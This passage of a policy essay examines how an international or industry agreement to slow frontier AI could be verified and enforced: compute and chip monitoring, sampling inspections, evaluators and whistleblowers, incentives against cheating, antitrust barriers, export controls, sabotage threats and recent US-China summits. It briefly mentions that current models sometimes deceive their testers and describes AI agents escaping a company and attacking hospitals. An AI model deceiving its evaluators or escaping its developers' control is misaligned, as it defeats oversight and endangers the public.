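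Harack and colleagues therefore prefer separate monitoring devices attached to a data centre's network. These devices can use older and simpler chips, which both sides could inspect or even manufacture together. The researchers think engineers might build them within months, but nobody has shown that the devices would work in thousands of data centres.

### Checking what a cluster is running

Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering users' questions requires much less communication. Meters on the power supply or network could detect the difference. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone would be enough against a determined state. They see more promise in limiting the connections between chips. Groups of, say, 128 chips would have fast internal links and slow external ones, so they could serve customers but couldn't efficiently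 train a large model together. This would need only small changes to existing equipment.

Inspectors could also check a sample of a data centre's work:

1. The data centre records each job and gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that identifies the data without revealing them.
2. The inspectors choose some jobs at random.
3. The data centre sends those jobs to a neutral facility that both sides have built and guard together.
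4. Computers there confirm that the fingerprints match, run the jobs again and report only whether they followed the rules.

If 1 per cent of the recorded jobs broke the rules, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Sampling can't check work that is missing from the record, so inspectors would also compare the recorded work with what the chips could have done. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If training uses 40 per cent of that, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. Suppose a site runs 10,000 chips for 30 days and inspectors can account for 95 per cent of that time. The remaining 5 per cent would allow about 5 × 10²³ operations, half the limit for a training run in MIRI's draft treaty. If inspectors could account for only 80 per cent, the remaining time would allow a run of twice the limit.

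IFP describes another possibility, an AI inspector that would read a company's secret records, report only whether the company had kept the agreement, and then erase its own memory. Both sides would have to trust the AI, which would be hard because current models sometimes deceive the people testing them. Neither spot checks nor AI inspectors are ready for use.

### Evaluators and whistleblowers

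Some violations would be visible only to people who knew how a company worked. Evaluators embedded in the company could notice that it had skipped a safety test or used a new model for research during a waiting period. Under the plan Amodei published in September 2026, these evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic wants governments to require its rivals to admit such evaluators too.

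Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. This precedent is only partly encouraging, because American supervisors worked inside the largest banks before the 2008 financial crisis and did not prevent it. Evaluators would also miss a project in a building they never entered. They would work better under an American law than under a treaty with China, because neither government is likely to give the other's experts the access an employee has.

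Whistleblowers can reveal things no instrument would detect, such as a small project or an order to deceive inspectors. A law can encourage them by giving them a safe way to report and forbidding employers to punish them. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, and IFP recommends a federal law as well. But American laws would not protect an engineer in China, who could go to prison for telling foreigners about a secret state project. Whistleblowing may also become less useful as AI does more of the research, because fewer people will know what a project is doing.

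### How large a hidden project would have to be

The size of project that inspectors must find depends on the limit they are enforcing. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, while other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the limit at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷. This table shows how long a site would take to reach each limit, assuming again that training uses 40 per cent of a chip's peak speed:

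| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ | Would satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years | No |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years | Probably not |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years | Usually, unless someone has hidden it |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months | Very likely, as it would be difficult to hide |

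A strict limit is harder to enforce than a loose one. A site with 1,000 chips could exceed 10²⁴ operations in a month, and satellites would probably miss a site that small. A project would need about 80,000 chips and 80 megawatts to exceed 10²⁷ operations within a year. But breaking the strict limit would matter less at first, since a training run just over it would still be far smaller than GPT-4's.

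A hidden project would have to use chips that inspectors failed to find. The AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, estimates in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America and China could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That total would be about 2 million, so if inspectors missed 1.5 per cent of it, about 30,000 would stay hidden.

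A project with 30,000 H100-equivalents would need between 30 and 36 megawatts. If housed in one building, it would be about three times as large as the smallest sites that satellites find reliably. It would take 2.6 years to reach the limit of 10²⁷ operations. Nobody knows how likely discovery would be, but the chance would grow the longer the project ran. If satellites, spies and whistleblowers together had a 10 per cent chance of exposing the project each year, the chance of exposure before it reached the limit would be 24 per cent. At 30 per cent a year, it would be 61 per cent.

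A party that exceeded a limit would not necessarily get ahead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects that within two years the largest training run could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, more than 80 times as many as this project would have. The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project with 1.5 per cent of a country's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Even a 10 per cent chance of exposure each year compounds to 65 per cent over ten years.

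The estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of chips is the weakest part of this argument. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million chips were smuggled into China, a range more than 40 times as wide as the 30,000 chips that would stay hidden under the inspection estimate. Inspectors with access to sales records would know more than Epoch does, but their count would have to be far more precise. The planners acknowledge in *Additional research for Plan A* that they disagreed about hidden projects and remain very uncertain.

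Koopmanschap and Barten put the rough upper limit for a hidden cluster at about a million chips, which could perform 10²⁷ operations in a month. But a million H100-equivalents in one place would be nearly as large as Colossus 2. They think even a cluster a tenth that size would be difficult to hide, but they can't rule it out.

### Four hard cases

As algorithms improve, a violation requires fewer chips. If the number halved every year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need 1,250 in three years, too few for satellites to find reliably. More energy-efficient chips add to the problem. Epoch projects that by late 2028 the Omaha site will use about 0.44 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that efficiency, a 10-megawatt site would have the computing power of about 23,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the number of chips needed falls, finding hidden sites will become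 impractical long before tracking new chips or watching known ones does. An agreement could lower its limits every year, but it would then cover many more harmless users.

Research done by running models is harder to check than training. A thousand copies of a model designing experiments may use the same chips in much the same way as a thousand copies answering customers. Slow links between groups of chips would stop a company from training a large model but would let its models keep doing research. To tell research from customer service, someone would have to see what the models were working on, which is among a company's most valuable secrets. Amodei's proposed wait before a new model helps build the next one therefore depends much more on evaluators inside the company than on satellites or chip counts.

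Developers may also learn to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency. Harack and colleagues assume they will, so their plans cover small data centres as well as large ones. There are between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts. If one team could visit 50 a year, inspecting them all annually would take between 200 and 600 teams, compared with at most 27 for the largest sites alone. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track the chips themselves, since a registry makes it possible to count chips across different buildings.

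Chips already in use can't gain features that only a factory can add, and many have no public record of where they went. Countries would have to declare their chips when they joined an agreement, and inspectors could fit monitoring devices to the network equipment around them. If the registry records every new chip, the hidden stock can't grow, and it should shrink as old chips break down or become obsolete. But better algorithms would make each remaining chip more useful, so the danger would decline only if the stock declined faster than algorithms improved.

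### How reassurance can expose secrets

An inspection that proves a country is keeping an agreement may also show its enemies where to attack. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main obstacle to arms control. If inspectors can't be sure of catching a violation without seeing more than the country can safely reveal, the two sides can't make a deal, even if both would prefer one to an arms race.

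Coe and Vaynman found this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War. They estimate that these arms races account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the world over two centuries. The fear can be justified. In the 1990s, American intelligence used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the people who protected Saddam Hussein.

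AI is a difficult case by this reasoning. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place it in a "dead zone" for arms control, because inspectors trying to tell military AI from civilian AI would have to examine economic and military secrets. A list of data centres would help inspectors, but also anyone planning missile strikes. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies agree to make military AI easy to recognise, for instance by using different hardware for it. But armies may not want rivals to know which of their systems use AI.

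The neutral facility that Harack and colleagues propose is meant to avoid this problem by giving inspectors an answer without the data behind it. If it works, it would make agreements possible that weren't before. It would be most useful for protecting company secrets, but Harack and colleagues expect rules about AI in weapons to be only partly verifiable even after five years of effort. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where Harack works, notes that a scheme suited to traffic statistics might be impractical for state secrets.

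### Nuclear inspections and the Biological Weapons Convention

Nuclear inspectors have had some success in checking compliance without exposing much else about the weapons. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart without opening the missile, by measuring the neutrons that their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no comparable physical test for whether a system is dangerous.

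The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If that much goes missing in a form ready for use, the agency aims to find out within about a month. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) studies which of the agency's methods might suit AI. Chips, like plutonium, are scarce and countable. But the number of chips needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, while physics keeps the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb nearly constant.

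The IAEA has also failed badly. In the 1980s its inspectors found nothing wrong at the nuclear sites Iraq had declared, while Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium elsewhere. The world learned the extent of the programme only after the Gulf War. In 1997 the agency introduced a voluntary additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access to undeclared places. An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres would have the same weakness as the original inspections.

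The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in institutes that also did civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a leak, but Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and nobody could prove otherwise.

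A whistleblower did more than any satellite to expose the Soviet biological weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, which had by then been running for about 15 years. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

Other countries then spent years negotiating a system of inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, saying it would not catch cheats and would put the secrets of its companies and its biological defence programme at risk. This was the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe. Compliance is especially difficult to check in biology because a laboratory can use the same equipment to make vaccines or weapons.

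An AI agreement would share features with both treaties. Inspectors could count chips much as they count nuclear material, but the same chips, like the equipment in a biology laboratory, can do both permitted and forbidden work. Limits on the number of chips or the size of training runs would be the easiest to check, at least until better algorithms made small sites dangerous. A rule about what companies may do with their models would be much harder to check. Without inspectors who could see the work, such a rule would depend on trust as heavily as the Biological Weapons Convention does.

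## Making parties keep to an agreement

Inspectors can discover a violation but can't end it, so an agreement lasts only if each party expects to lose more than it would gain by cheating.

### How soon a rival must notice

Suppose two rivals have agreed to hold back. While both keep the agreement, each gets a benefit worth c a month. A party that cheats gets a larger benefit, d, for each of the k months before its rival notices. Both then race permanently, and each gets only r a month. Each party also values later months less, multiplying the value of next month by m, a number below 1, the month after by m², and so on.

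Over all future months, keeping the agreement is worth c/(1 − m). Cheating brings in d(1 − mᵏ)/(1 − m) before the rival notices and r × mᵏ/(1 − m) afterwards. Keeping the agreement is therefore at least as good as cheating when:

mᵏ ≥ (d − c)/(d − r)

If c is 3, d is 5 and r is 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. With m at 0.9, the rival has to notice cheating within six months. Keeping the agreement is worth 30 in total, while cheating is worth 28.7 if it goes unnoticed for six months and 30.9 if it goes unnoticed for seven. With m at 0.8, the rival has to notice within three months.

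A party's m depends on both its patience and how soon it expects the race to end. A government that expects superintelligence to settle everything within a year or two has little reason to protect an agreement's later benefits, so its m is low. Talk of the race ending soon therefore makes agreements harder to keep. If m were 0.99, the same agreement could survive a delay of 68 months.

In practice, a rival may not notice cheating. With the same payoffs, cheating isn't worthwhile for an impatient government, with m at 0.9, if the rival has at least an 11 per cent chance of noticing each month, or 76 per cent over a year. For a patient government, with m at 0.99, about 1 per cent a month is enough, or 11 per cent over a year. A 30 per cent yearly chance of exposing a hidden data centre would deter the patient government but not the impatient one.

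Penalties and rewards change the deadline. These are the results with m at 0.9:

| Change | New value | Rival must notice within |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6 months |
| Sanctions make life after cheating worse | r falls from 1 to 0 | 8 months |
| Shared benefits make the agreement more valuable | c rises from 3 to 3.5 | 9 months |
| Limits on chips reduce what a cheat can gain | d falls from 5 to 4 | 10 months |
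| The cheat pays a single fine when the rival notices | Fine of 20 | 10 months |
| Lawsuits make the agreement costly to keep | c falls from 3 to 2.5 | 4 months |

Fudenberg and Koh find a similar deadline in their model of two companies. At moderate levels of danger, the threat of an all-out race can keep both companies pacing, but only if each learns of the other's progress soon enough. When α is 2, β is 1, the discount rate is 3 and safety research is at half of top speed, the longest tolerable delay grows about sevenfold as the danger, λ, rises from 0.6 to 0.9. Companies that fear the race more can therefore tolerate slower inspection. Embedded evaluators would shorten the delay by reporting on models before their release.

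A threat to race for ever is also dangerous if inspectors make mistakes. With a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each month, the agreement would have a 30 per cent chance of collapsing by accident within three years. A milder rule would let the parties return to the agreement after a period of racing. In the example with m at 0.9, five months of racing is enough to deter a party that expects its rival to detect cheating within three months. But five months of racing might produce models that nobody can safely contain, so even a temporary punishment could harm everyone.

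### When cheating wins outright

The calculation assumes that the rival can still respond after k months. If the cheating party has won the race by then, it gets a winner's payoff instead of r. Suppose that payoff is 10 a month and winning takes six months. With m at 0.9, cheating is worth 76.6, against 30 for keeping the agreement. Greater patience doesn't deter cheating here, because a more patient party values a permanent victory even more.

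The Lowy Institute article argues that the threat of retaliation might not deter anyone in a race to AGI. Nuclear deterrence works because the victim of an attack can still strike back, but a state that loses the race to AGI might never get the chance.

In that case, the rival has to notice and respond before the cheater wins. If winning takes twelve months and an effective response takes four, the rival has to notice within eight. A small secret project leaves plenty of time if the AI Futures Project is right that it would need more than a decade. A country that openly expelled the inspectors and put all its chips to work could move much faster.

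The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without signing a treaty. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed with a long series of tests, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. The Americans noticed at once, but the Soviets had already prepared. An AI agreement could reduce the danger from this kind of preparation by limiting how many chips each side has, or how quickly it could connect them for a large training run.

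### Licences, fines and lawsuits

Governments can punish their own companies far more easily than they can punish each other. The strongest tool is a licence that a company would need to train or sell models above some threshold. A regulator could withdraw it before anyone was hurt, and the company would lose its income from those models. But a government that relied on the company's models for defence might hesitate to withdraw its licence, so the regulator would need smaller penalties too.

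A fine deters a company only if it is large compared with the gain from cheating. If a company could gain $500 million by skipping a waiting period and had a one-in-four chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $2 billion. California's 2025 law on frontier AI allows at most $1 million per violation. The European Union's AI Act comes much closer, allowing fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models.

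Auditors and embedded evaluators can find violations but can't punish them. Karpf (2026) criticises Amodei's comparison with banking on these grounds in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose serious penalties. One bill in the House of Representatives would require outside audits and incident reports. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), it was one of eleven AI bills that had cleared committee by September, but none had reached a vote of the full House.

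Liability lets the people a company harms sue it, so courts can punish carelessness that no regulator foresaw. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October a House Democrat published a draft law that would make it easier to sue AI developers. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest disasters. Liability also can't replace a penalty for breaking a pacing rule, because a company that broke one without causing an accident would usually owe nothing.

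### When slowing down together is illegal

Without such a law, companies could try to bind one another by contract, but American competition law may forbid it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but if it fixes prices, divides up markets or restricts output, they normally condemn it without considering the reasons.

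A joint pause looks like a restriction on output, as Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains. The risk depends on how companies arrange it. Felstead assesses several versions, four of them from a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which companies stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
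| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause when one model fails | Uncertain, but easier to defend if the auditor is independent and the tests are objective |
| The companies agree with one another to pause | High |
| The companies set a minimum price for safer models, to pay for safety research | High, because this is price fixing |
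| A law requires the companies to pause | None |

The companies could say they were protecting the public, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. A society of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI companies, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from them. But a company's lawyers also have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

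Antitrust law is a particular problem for enforcing a pause between companies. A pause works better if companies make firm commitments, notify one another, allow inspections and punish anyone who cheats, but these measures also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, making subscriptions less valuable. The case rests on public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day his policy chief said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

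The plaintiffs treat this sequence as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. They don't claim that the safety worries are fake, and they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A company's public statement that it would slow down if others did may not amount to an agreement, and the court will have to decide what separates the two.

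### The request for an exemption

Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in a version of the annual defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies have since approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

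The Trump administration has been hostile to exempting AI companies from antitrust law. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, rejected a waiver in September. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies. He questioned whether companies could sincerely want both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Critics outside the government are also suspicious. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

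The suspicion is reasonable, because a pact to slow down could protect today's leading companies from competition and save them money. But it is a stronger reason to oppose a broad exemption than a narrow one, since companies could discuss dangerous capabilities and the conditions for a pause without discussing prices or customers.

Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted the agencies to publish guidance. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that harm competition. Several favoured business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it plans to challenge a proposed arrangement.

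Guidance would reassure companies about federal prosecutors, but it wouldn't stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs like the four consumers from suing. A law requiring the slowdown would solve more of the problem, since companies that obey a legal duty aren't conspiring. It would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary pact. Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle to a private agreement, but it isn't a reason to oppose legislation such as Amodei's November plan.

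### Export controls and sanctions

No court can fine the United States or China for breaking an agreement, so each has to hold the other to it by using something the other wants. China wants chips, since Huawei makes only a small fraction of what Nvidia does. The United States could sell China chips while China kept the agreement and stop if it cheated.

Chip controls give Washington leverage only if they depend on what China does. Controls that apply regardless may weaken China, but they give it no reason to keep an agreement. In November 2026 the United States announced new curbs on AI chips, which analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect to strain relations with Beijing. The curbs could help enforce an agreement if Washington offered to lift them in return for verified restraint.

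A president might struggle to make that offer credible. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports that the Senate's defence bill includes the AI OVERWATCH Act. The version introduced in the House would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China. That would stop a president from selling chips carelessly, but it would also make a president's promise to sell them less reliable.

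The United States can't take chips back once they are sold. The computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad is better leverage because the owner can cut off access within minutes. But the threat of doing so weakens over time, because each new restriction gives China more reason to make its own chips.

Trade sanctions could punish a wider range of violations, but the United States and China can both retaliate. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and the two governments then agreed to a truce. Each can impose large economic losses on the other for cheating, but may hesitate to punish a small violation.

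Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no country could protect Iran with a veto. The sanctions returned in 2025. But the United States had abandoned the agreement in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. A country that gives up something valuable in exchange for sanctions relief also needs protection against the other side breaking its promise.

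### Sharing benefits and matching commitments

Parties also have more to lose by cheating if the agreement itself is valuable. In the example, raising the value of the agreement by half a point extends the deadline from six months to nine, while a full point of sanctions extends it only to eight. Countries that hold back could receive cheap access to advanced models, a share of the profits, or new medicines that AI helps discover.

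A party that promised to share the benefits of AI could refuse once it had won the race. The promise is easier to believe if the benefits arrive every month while the agreement lasts, so that neither side has to wait for the other's generosity. The parties could also jointly own some data centres in countries that neither controls.

Sharing technology as part of an agreement can help a country cheat. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and gain access to civilian nuclear technology. India never joined the treaty, but Canada had supplied it with a research reactor for peaceful use, and India used that reactor to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974. In an AI agreement, medicines developed with AI and supervised access to a model would be safer to share than chips or the model itself, which a country could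 use to train a more powerful model.

A state may also fear holding back while its rival doesn't. It can avoid this with a commitment that takes effect only when the rival matches it, so the worst result is the race that would have happened anyway. Both states still need a way to detect cheating after the agreement starts.

Anthropic made an offer of this kind in June 2026. Felstead quotes the company's statement that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". Anthropic added that a credible pause requires specifying what starts it, what ends it and who decides. Without an agreed judge, each company could claim that its rivals had not met the condition.

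President Kennedy made a similar commitment in June 1963, when he said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Two months later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. But a commitment that requires too many parties may never take effect. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and thirty years later it is still not in force. An AI agreement could start with the United States and China and let other countries join later.

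### Mutual assured AI malfunction

None of these penalties is enough if a state expects to win before its rivals can impose them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that rivals threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to winning. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither side will start a nuclear war if both would be destroyed.

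A state that saw a rival trying to use AI to dominate would start by spying on the rival's project and covertly disrupting a training run with cyberattacks. If that failed, it could attack the project's power supply or cooling, and finally fire missiles at its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that great powers are already vulnerable to such attacks. They want states to make the stand-off more stable by explaining in advance how they would respond, building data centres away from cities and allowing inspections. Fudenberg and Koh note that the AI Futures Project also outlines how a threat to data centres might sustain cooperation.

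Rivals' threat to stop a state that breaks the agreement is meant to keep it from gaining by cheating. If winning is worth 1, keeping the agreement 0.5, and trying to win and failing 0, a state will keep the agreement if it thinks its rivals have more than a 50 per cent chance of stopping it, so the rivals don't have to be certain of success.

They do have to notice the bid in time, and satellite pictures alone wouldn't reveal it. Supporters of MAIM can reply that a frontier project employs many people whom spies could recruit, and that AI companies' computer security is poor. Both advantages may shrink as AI replaces researchers and companies improve their security, which would make models harder to sabotage as well as to steal.

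It is also unclear what would count as a bid for dominance. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. One answer is to choose a specific red line, such as AI research that runs without human direction. Another is to leave the line somewhat vague, because a state that doesn't know exactly where it is may stay well away. But a state may also cross a vague line without realising, and its rival may attack a project that was never a threat.

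The risk of escalation makes the threat harder to believe. Suppose an attack on a data centre has a 10 per cent chance of starting a major war, and the attacker considers such a war twice as bad as living under its rival's dominance. Even if the attack is certain to stop the project, it makes sense only if the project has more than a 20 per cent chance of giving the rival dominance. If the attack works only half the time, that chance must exceed 40 per cent. A state might therefore delay an attack until it has little time left to act.

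Supporters reply that covert sabotage carries less risk than missiles. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges without starting a war, though Iran soon replaced them. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, and Iraq responded by expanding its secret nuclear programme. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as did Soviet officials in 1969, but neither country attacked.

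Sabotage may also only delay a project, since the victim can keep copies of its model, rebuild and hide the next project better. A few months could still give rivals enough time to catch up or negotiate. MAIM would work better alongside a treaty than instead of one, because a treaty could define the red line and give inspectors access to the data centres. States would then be less likely to attack by mistake, but a state that found a real violation would still have to decide whether stopping it was worth the risk of war.

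## Whether governments and companies would agree

Penalties can only enforce an agreement that the parties have already made. By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of accidents and, according to the United States, to keep people in charge of major military operations. Six American technology companies had promised the White House that they would have themselves audited. None of these promises limits how fast anyone develops AI, but they show what each party now accepts and what it still refuses.

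### Three summits in one year

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

After meeting Xi in Beijing in May 2026, Trump told reporters that they had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). When someone asked which guardrails, he said the standard ones. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* thought the summit's less noticed achievement was starting to build institutions through which the two countries could manage their vulnerability to each other.

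Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Trump played down what it would produce. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that on 24 September he said he wanted to leave the subject of guardrails "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. The next night the White House announced a new regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a new channel for communicating about AI incidents.

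The United States and China both confirmed a channel for AI incidents, and both said they would speed up work on communicating in military crises (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Treasury Secretary Bessent had earlier proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). But nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

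The "super intelligence" dialogue is about AI in general. Trump prefers that term to "artificial intelligence", and the two leaders agreed to use it for the whole technology. The dialogue therefore doesn't show that either government has a policy on AI far more capable than people.

The US and Chinese leaders met for the third time on 19 November in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC that they thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The following day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and he counted this among the trip's main achievements.

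### Where the two accounts of Shenzhen differ

The Chinese account is a state news agency report edited by Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. It says Xi told Trump that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention guardrails or military decisions. The report says the two sides "agreed" to draw up a plan for stable relations, but it presents cooperation on AI as something Xi called for.

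Bessent's account also varies. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first speaks of "any military decisions", then says that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then chose its own targets, that would satisfy the second version but not the first.

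Xi's words fit either version, and China may have chosen not to publicise a military understanding. But neither account quotes a joint text, so if the two governments disagree about what they promised, each can choose the reading that suits it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

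The September channel is the firmer of the two results because both governments have confirmed it. The dialogue is harder to assess because the White House promised an exchange by November, but neither the Reuters nor the Xinhua report on Shenzhen mentions one.

### A hotline is not a limit

An incident channel could still prevent a disaster. Suppose a group of AI agents escapes from an American company, as OpenAI's did in July, and attacks hospitals in Shanghai. Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether the United States had ordered the attack. If an American official called to explain and sent the technical details needed to stop the agents, that might prevent retaliation.

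The call would not slow the company that had lost control of its agents. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. They banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere that August, but they did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, and in those nine years the Soviet stockpile of warheads roughly tripled. The hotline may have improved relations enough to make later limits easier, but a very fast arms race continued while it was in place.

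A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Analysts quoted in The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) thought the new channel would matter more in the long run than the tariff truce the leaders extended at the same meeting. They may well be right, since tariffs change often. But to tell whether the two governments are approaching a slowdown, a reader should look for announcements that name an activity that has to stop, a number that defines when it has to stop, and a person with the right to check. The announcements of September and November name none of these.

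### How much weight to give a refusal

Trump has repeatedly rejected a slowdown. He told the United Nations on 22 September that he would not stifle something that would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it (Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026)). Earlier that day the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had asked the leading countries to share information about new dangers and create a common framework for managing them. According to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026), Trump sees AI mainly as a contest with China, and he and his allies consider the companies' warnings exaggerated or self-serving. On the day he spoke of minimum guardrails in Shenzhen, Trump also said he would not allow strong regulation meant to suppress the technology, and the two statements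 are consistent only if the guardrails are very light.

The best-known Chinese refusal is less clear than it sounds. On 14 September, when a reporter asked about Amodei's essay on slowing down, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". But Amodei had also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and asked Washington to keep restricting chip sales to China. Guo could have been objecting to those points rather than to slowing down. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that he also said all parties should work together on AI, and that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks.

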